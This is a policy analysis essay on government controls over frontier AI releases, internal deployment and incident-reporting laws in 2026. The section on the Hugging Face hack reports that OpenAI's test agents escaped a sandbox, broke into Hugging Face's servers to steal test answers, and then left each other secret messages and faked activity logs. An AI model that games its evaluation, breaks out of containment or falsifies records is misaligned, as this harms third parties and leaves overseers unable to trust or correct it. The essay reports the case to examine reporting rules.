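OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices, one headed by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who had no formal part in the request, spoke to Altman that Wednesday because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of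 the government had tested and approved the model.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI sent names and officials responded with comments. The limited preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was acting at the government's request because it saw this as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also said that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them.

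General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, though the government may not have caused much of that delay. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human attackers before the full launch, and it gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as one reason for a phased release. If it had scheduled that testing before the White House called, the request may have added almost no delay. However, Altman told staff that this was not his preferred arrangement.

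The request may have changed the product as well as its release date. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. OpenAI may already have planned some of these changes.

### Why a voluntary request can bind

No law required OpenAI to agree to the request. But the request came 12 days after Anthropic had lost its two best models, so OpenAI's managers could easily see that refusing might lead to a similar loss.

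Calder, the invented company from earlier, earns $30 million a week from a new model. Officials ask it to limit the launch to approved customers for two weeks, which would cost it no more than $60 million. If Calder refuses, it may receive a letter that shuts down the model for ten weeks, which would cost it $300 million. On money alone, Calder should agree if it thinks the chance of a letter is above one in five (60 ÷ 300). The risk of a letter can therefore be enough to persuade Calder, even if nobody makes a threat. Doubts about the law hardly help Calder, because it would keep losing $30 million a week while a court considered them.

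The threat could weaken because officials have their own reasons to settle. As Rozenshtein points out, a long ban on a leading American model would hurt confidence in the whole industry. If Calder expects officials to relent after 19 days, as they did with Anthropic, the closure would cost only about $81 million. By the same calculation, refusing would then be the better choice unless the chance of a letter was at least about 74 per cent.

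In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the programme "voluntary" in name only for the same reason. OpenAI may well have cooperated anyway, since Axios's source says it was working with the administration on the launch before the Anthropic letter. But the next developer will know about Kessler's answer when it decides whether to cooperate.

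### Who chooses the customers?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen the organisations themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar scheme called Daybreak. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, a new programme called Gold Eagle would require them to get government approval before bringing partners into a launch.

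The White House denied that the government controls releases. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official's statement that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." That may accurately describe the June order, which is voluntary, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened that month, when Lutnick exempted named partners by letter and Altman told his staff that officials were approving customers one at a time. Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing, but he wrote publicly that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

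A government that can choose a model's customers can also use that power for purposes other than safety. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping the most powerful models from allied countries after the export controls ended, while criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. Risk alone doesn't explain that policy, since a British hospital might need help with its cyber defences as badly as an American one.

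### A framework nobody can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, and the next day it discussed the design with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September CBS News reported that it was still unpublished.

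Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so it needs an early review more than a closed one does.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If an adversary knew which hacking tests the government used and what score triggered a review, it would learn something about American priorities, and a developer with the same information could train its model to score just below the threshold. That justifies classifying the tests and thresholds, as the administration did. It doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework, which The Next Web points out is not classified, because no military secret would be revealed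 by publishing who has to be consulted, how long each step takes and what happens in a dispute.

Smaller developers complained, understandably, because a company left out of the discussions cannot tell whether its next model is covered or who might count as a trusted partner. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer that delays a launch is following the framework, going beyond it or just running late.

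### Arbitrary, punitive or neither

Critics make two complaints about the June controls, one better supported than the other. The more serious is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein considers that move legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court. When the export letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities.

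The administration says it acted reluctantly and on technical grounds. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5 could help make a working cyberweapon, and officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he attributed to the federal testing centre.

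OpenAI's treatment is evidence against the charge that the administration had a vendetta against Anthropic. Two weeks after the letter, officials restrained OpenAI, a company they were on good terms with, and gave a similar reason. They were much gentler with OpenAI, but if Sacks is right, that is because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic had refused one. Hegseth's remarks show that one senior official was pleased, but they don't show that he or anyone else acted out of spite, so the charge remains unproven.

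The complaint that the decision was arbitrary is much stronger, and it holds even if the danger was real. In its letter, Commerce gave Anthropic no details of the risk and cited no published threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

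Anthropic does not oppose giving the government power to block a model. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to do so when outside assessors find the model unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Such a law would differ from the June controls, which let the same few officials decide that a model was dangerous, shut it down and set the terms for its return.

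### China and the Grok blocks

China has required advance approval since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the service to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests, which check for forbidden content, much of it political. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse.

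The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system mostly screens services rather than blocking them, but it can still delay a release. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, 168 days later, the day several Chinese companies launched with official clearance. Baidu would have spent some of that time improving a rushed product anyway. The shared launch date is better evidence that the regulator delayed releases than the length of the wait, because rival companies rarely finish their work on the same day.

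A government can also block a service that is already running, and in January 2026 several tried this with Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and some children. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, then opened an investigation under a law that allows heavy fines and, in extreme cases, a court-ordered block.

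On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user worldwide. It also stopped Grok from generating new images of that kind, but only in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company gave assurances.

It is impossible to say which government caused the change, because California's attorney general had also opened an inquiry and the public was furious. But the second half of the announcement is unusually good evidence that law made a difference. On the same day, the company removed a feature where the law forbade it and kept it elsewhere, which gives a clear view of what it would have done without the rule.

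The levers differ most in how quickly they work and in what a developer can do about them:

| Lever | Who acts, and on what authority | Speed | What refusal costs | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary American review | NSA director and other officials, under the June order | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Nothing under the order, but a risk of export controls | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
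| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department, under export-control law | Immediate | Fines and prison | Reconsideration by the bureau, or a narrow court challenge |
| Request to stagger a launch | White House offices, with no specific statute | Days | A risk of export controls | None, only negotiation |
| Chinese filing | Cyberspace Administration, under the 2023 measures | Often months | No lawful public service in China | In practice, revising and filing again |
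| National block | Communications regulators, under domestic internet law | Days | That country's users | Usually negotiation |

Chinese companies do not have to file models that they develop or use but do not offer to the public. The voluntary American review likewise covers the period before a developer gives a model to outside partners. Only the June letter restricted work inside a developer. It did so by nationality, so an American engineer at Anthropic could keep using Mythos 5 but a Canadian colleague could not.

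## What can a developer still do when its releases are controlled?

A control on release stops a developer from selling a model but not from using it internally. In June, for example, an American engineer who could lawfully keep using Mythos 5 could also use it to help build the next model. Release controls also don't affect comparable models whose weights other companies have published, and a developer that finds the controls intolerable might move to another country. Internal use is the largest of these gaps, and it grew quickly during 2026.

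### Work inside the company

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and the company estimated that their productivity rose fourfold on average. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) adds that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for unintended aims before releasing it widely inside the company. By comparison, officials may have up to 30 days under the June order.

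Claude now writes about 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and took part in more than 90 per cent. None of the work was fully autonomous. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened the agents' actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion actions that month.

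OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More recent results are rather uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

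These figures measure activity better than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

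METR, which Anthropic allowed to study its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

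If officials hold a model back for 90 days, a developer working at twice its old pace makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in 180 days. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace would give 99 to 261 days. The gain comes from staff using the model internally, which they would do with or without the delay. The delay might even speed up research slightly, because chips that are not serving customers can run experiments. If the true speedup is near 1.1, internal use is a minor gap in a release control, but if it is near two, staff may already be using a stronger model by the time officials approve the one under review.

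### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules treat internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. They trace weaknesses in these rules to product-safety law's assumptions that a company finishes developing a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale.

It is often unclear whether the rules cover a developer's internal use of its models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would oblige developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but the ban meant to enforce this applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The EU's Act probably covers a company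 that puts an AI system into service for its own use, though it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company could not properly claim this exemption for a system that speeds up its commercial model development, but this is untested.

The rules also don't account for how fast internal models can change. A developer has a reason to keep a released model stable because customers build on it, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily in February. By March the system may have quite different abilities, but the company won't have had to disclose anything if it judged each adjustment too small to matter. Although California and New York require a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter, the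 company decides which changes are substantial between summaries.

The hardest problem with internal models is that a regulator may be unable to show that a rule covers the company. It normally has to show this before it can demand information, judge compliance and enforce the rule. But to do so, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how staff use it, and it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the rule applies.

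This circularity is less of a problem than it sounds for the handful of companies at the frontier, because everyone knows who they are and New York makes them register. Officials with a general power to ask questions could require each company to list every model it uses internally. They would still struggle to check that the list was complete, or that a two-page summary matched the test results behind it. Under the EU's code, for instance, regulators get a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when the company places that model on the market.

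### Weights that nobody can recall

A government can still forbid companies to host or use a model after people have downloaded its weights. Such a ban matters for banks and hospitals, but it does little to deter a criminal who runs the model on a rented server.

Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models, which roughly indicates how long a release control can keep a capability scarce. Suppose Calder, the invented company, is ready to launch on 1 March, and an open-weight rival working independently will publish a comparable model on 1 July whether or not Calder is delayed. If officials delay Calder by 30 days, it launches on 31 March. If they delay it by 90 days, it launches on 30 May, only about a month before anyone can download an equivalent model.

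The result changes if the rival trains its model on Calder's answers, because the rival then can't start in earnest until Calder launches. In that case, a 90-day delay could push the open model back to late September. Officials therefore need to know how much open-weight developers depend on access to closed models, since a delay protects the public for much longer if they depend on it heavily.

The average lag can understate or overstate how far open-weight models are behind. It compares published models, so the best open-weight models are further behind the ones that closed developers have not released. But an open model can catch up sooner on the particular skill that worries officials, as Kimi K2.7 did when it reproduced the attack that had led to Fable 5's recall. A four-month lag can also mean a larger difference in capability than it once did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has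 sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

### Could a developer leave?

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Energy Department, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that no single country can limit which AI capabilities exist. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, in hiring or medicine for example, but he objects to the assumption that they can control the development of stronger models in the same way.

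An agreement to restrain AI would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, but training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks from outside like running a weather forecast. Koonin also expects countries to abandon any agreement that becomes costly, as many did with climate targets, and to do so more readily with AI because it brings military power. AI's benefits also give many groups a reason to oppose restraint, including oncologists and farmers as well as technology companies.

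Koonin applies the same reasoning to proposals to supervise AI laboratories the way banks are supervised. A bank cannot easily escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A laboratory that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source".

For today's frontier developers, this threat is weaker than it sounds. A model with 70 billion parameters is small by their standards, and the infrastructure behind the largest models is hard to hide or move. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. These may not all be for AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) calls Anthropic's infrastructure commitments colossal. A developer that moved would have to persuade its researchers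 to emigrate, find enough advanced chips, whose export Washington has already restricted, and take its weights with it. Taking weights abroad looks much more like an export than letting a foreigner prompt a model, so Commerce would have a stronger legal case than it had in June.

A developer that moved abroad would also remain subject to American rules on selling to Americans. Suppose 40 per cent of Calder's $30 million a week comes from other countries, and American officials can stop all its sales while it is based in the United States. If Calder moves, it still has to wait for approval to sell to Americans, but it can start selling elsewhere at once. Over a 90-day delay, that would save about $154 million in revenue. The computing power for a single frontier model probably costs more, so one delay would be a poor reason to rebuild the company abroad, though a long series of delays might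 be a good one.

Publishing the weights would be an even stranger way to escape the controls, because Calder would give away the product it wanted to sell. A company with another large business, such as advertising, could afford this more easily.

Koonin's argument is stronger for developers that are already abroad. No American rule governs what Alibaba or DeepSeek trains in China, and customers who cannot buy an American model may choose a Chinese one. But one country may still influence which models exist. If the United States stopped all its developers at once, the lag of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, suggests that others would reach the same level about four months later, or later still if they learn from American models. That would leave a fairly long time to repair software, though not long to agree on a treaty.

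Koonin proposes that developers keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and open them to a government body under confidentiality rules. Koonin prefers this to approval before release, which "implies the ability to stop something". In the month the paper appeared, the Commerce Department imposed a halt that lasted 19 days.

### What a delay still achieves

A delay costs the developer money and keeps the model from attackers for a while, but leaves its research largely untouched. For Calder, assuming that AI has doubled the pace of its research, the effects would be roughly these:

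| Effect on Calder | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, at $30 million a week | $129 million | $386 million |
| Time on the market before an independent open-weight rival catches up | 92 days | 32 days |
| Research done during the delay, in days at the old pace | 60 | 180 |

The lost sales can eventually slow internal research too, because sales help pay for the chips. Investors would probably cover a gap of a few weeks, but they might hesitate if delays became frequent, especially at a company that must pay for infrastructure even when it has nothing new to sell.

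Defenders gain time only if they have the model while attackers do not. Partners in OpenAI's limited preview had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before general release. Under the June order, officials have a model for 30 days before any partner gets it, so that period helps a hospital or power company only if officials share what they find. If Calder gave its model to defenders on 1 March and released it to the public 90 days later, defenders would have it to themselves until the public release, and would have another 32 days before the open-weight version appeared.

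A pre-release review gives regulators evidence, including some about internal use, because staff often work with variants of the models the company sells. But a review that begins with a planned release misses any model the developer intends to keep internal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only when one counts unreleased models. Officials could therefore test every released model carefully and still underestimate how fast the companies were moving.

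### Oversight that reaches internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on every model they use for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use the same model. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. It would publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The reports would cover what the models can do, who may use them, what staff use them for and which safeguards apply.

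Recognising that companies will resist a long list, the authors pick out four disclosures to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones;
- which safeguards it applies to the internal models;
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

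The share of changes that experts review would be especially informative at a company running 30,000 agents, because it would show how much of the process people still check. But if a developer publicly revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might rush to do the same, so Charnock and colleagues would let it give such figures to regulators in confidence.

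They concede that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. But a report can be uninformative without being false. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic described the speed-up its research got from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below twofold. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above twofold. A regulator who read only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to twofold.

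On-site evaluators could compare a developer's report with the records behind it. American nuclear plants already have on-site government inspectors who can see monitoring data as it comes in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. But this access is voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw it. A law could make the access compulsory, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress, would go further by requiring tests before internal use.

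Such a law would need a trigger other than release. Kwon and Casper suggest basing it on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or work with access to sensitive systems. This would target the right models, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the work honestly. A threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to measure, though it might cover a harmless model that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

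Congress could also get around the circular problem without passing a new law. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then ask for the evidence that the company removed from METR's public assessment. They would learn a good deal about one company at one moment, but would have to issue new subpoenas to stay informed.

Release controls could help enforce any of these measures. Kwon and Casper consider several penalties, including a ban on a company's external releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. A developer that needs new sales to pay for its data centres would have to take such a ban seriously, but one with enough investor money to last a year might accept it and keep working on the next model.

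## Do legal duties and fines change what developers do?

Most laws that bind frontier developers rely on fines and let the company decide whether to release a model. Such rules are already in force in California and the European Union, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and protect employees who raise concerns. The law firm O'Melveny notes that they must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A catastrophe is a single incident that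 causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or violating its own framework. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York went further than California in giving its financial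 regulator, the Department of Financial Services, broad power to write and enforce rules.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw it.

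| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (EU) | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

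Europe's fines are so new that the Commission has hardly had time to complete a case, since it must share its findings and hear the company's defence before imposing a fine. After the outcry over Grok's images in January 2026, the Commission opened its own investigation under an older law on online platforms.

Most large American developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers file their reports, acknowledges this and gives the uneven quality of voluntary reporting as the reason for the law. The duty to publish is therefore a weak constraint, judged by how much it changes what developers do. The duty to follow the published framework could be a stronger one, because before 2026 a company could abandon its framework without breaking any law written to enforce it.

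### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, to steal the answers to their test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated system with no internet access, but the agents found an unknown software flaw and got online. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible.

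Legislators created incident reporting for just this sort of event, but California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

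Arnold and Llerena doubted that the hack met every part of this definition. The agents may simply have used every available means to solve their task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later that summer, an independent report by METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish. The requirement of a higher catastrophic risk is still a problem, because a developer must interpret an incident before deciding whether to report it. Developers can most easily leave ambiguous incidents unreported, and those are the incidents that most need outside examination.

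The attack fits better under Europe's code, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days. But the underlying duties apply to models on the European market, and one of the two models in the attack had never been released.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the hack would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the statute, but the public learned about the hack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

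Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any event that reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure, even if nobody is hurt. They would keep the reports confidential and set fairly relaxed deadlines so that staff could deal with the emergency first. They also warn against tying reports to a company's own risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for those assessments, since the company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

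### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

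The second accusation, which is simpler to check, concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company says it is confident that it complies.

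OpenAI's newer framework lists the same four dangers as the EU code, and OpenAI says the framework explains how its practices meet particular regulations. So the law probably led OpenAI to write the document. If the Midas Project is right, though, the law had little effect on how the company tested its models, which is what matters for safety.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The emergency office's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, may clarify this a little, but it will combine the reports and remove the companies' names.

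*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends laws like SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the results. On this view, the law should be judged by the evidence it produces as well as by its fines, and the Hugging Face case is a failure by both standards.

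The hack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but in August *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it now wanted the law strengthened. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). California published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards on 18 November.

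### When a fine is large enough

A company has a financial reason to obey a rule when

*p* × *F* + *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the fine, *L* is the other losses it expects from breaking the rule (such as lost customers or damages), and *G* is what it gains by breaking it.

Thornbury, an invented company much larger than Calder, has revenue of $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year. It has committed in its framework not to release a model until a safeguard passes a test. The safeguard has failed, and fixing it would take 30 days. Most customers would keep paying for older models in the meantime, so the delay would cost a tenth of that month's revenue, or $300 million. Managers think there is a 50 per cent chance of a penalty if they release the model anyway.

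The table compares maximum fines and leaves out other losses. It includes SB 1047, which was vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts that bill's fines at up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Thornbury's model used $1 billion of computing power.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 50% chance | Chance at which it matches the $300 million gain |
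|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | None |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | None |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $50 million | None |
| SB 1047, repeat violation | $300 million | $150 million | 100% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.095 billion | $548 million | 27% |

Thornbury earns $1 million about every 14 minutes, so even a fine it was certain to receive under SB 53 would not affect its decision. The European fine would affect it if managers expected close to the maximum, but regulators often impose much less. A fine of 0.75 per cent of turnover, a quarter of the maximum, would have an expected cost of about $137 million, and releasing the model would again be the better choice. Delay also weakens the deterrent. If the full fine arrived three years later and Thornbury discounted future money at 30 per cent a year, as a company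 that expects very high returns might, the expected cost would fall from $548 million to about $249 million in today's money.

SB 53 can still deter breaches that save the company little. Assigning risk tiers to a model probably takes a few people a few weeks, so a $1 million fine might well exceed the cost of the work. The law is weakest when a company's own framework requires it to stop, because the company then gains most from ignoring it. Nearly all the deterrence then has to come from *L*. Thornbury would obey, whatever the fine, if it expected the breach to cost it $300 million in contracts with banks and hospitals. A public finding by the attorney general could therefore matter more than the fine.

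Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. If Thornbury's lawyers replaced "will not release until the safeguard passes" with "will consider the results of the test", the company could release the model after a failed test without breaching its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so weakening the promise would be embarrassing but not illegal. A regulator that can write its own minimum standards, as New York's can within limits, is better able to address this problem.

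Developers are more likely to be penalized if someone is looking for violations. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". This might deter violations more than a somewhat higher fine would, but not in a case like Thornbury's, where even the certainty of a $1 million fine would not be enough.

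### Suits by the states

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law and its law against public nuisances, the laws named on the cover of his complaint. Both are older and broader than SB 53. He had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

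The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and close monitoring but knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs of an escape for weeks. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

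Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order new practices and make OpenAI give up profits from the old ones. The company objects that he has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Since the hack, it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned agents. The suit can't have caused these steps because they came before it, though the investigation may have contributed.

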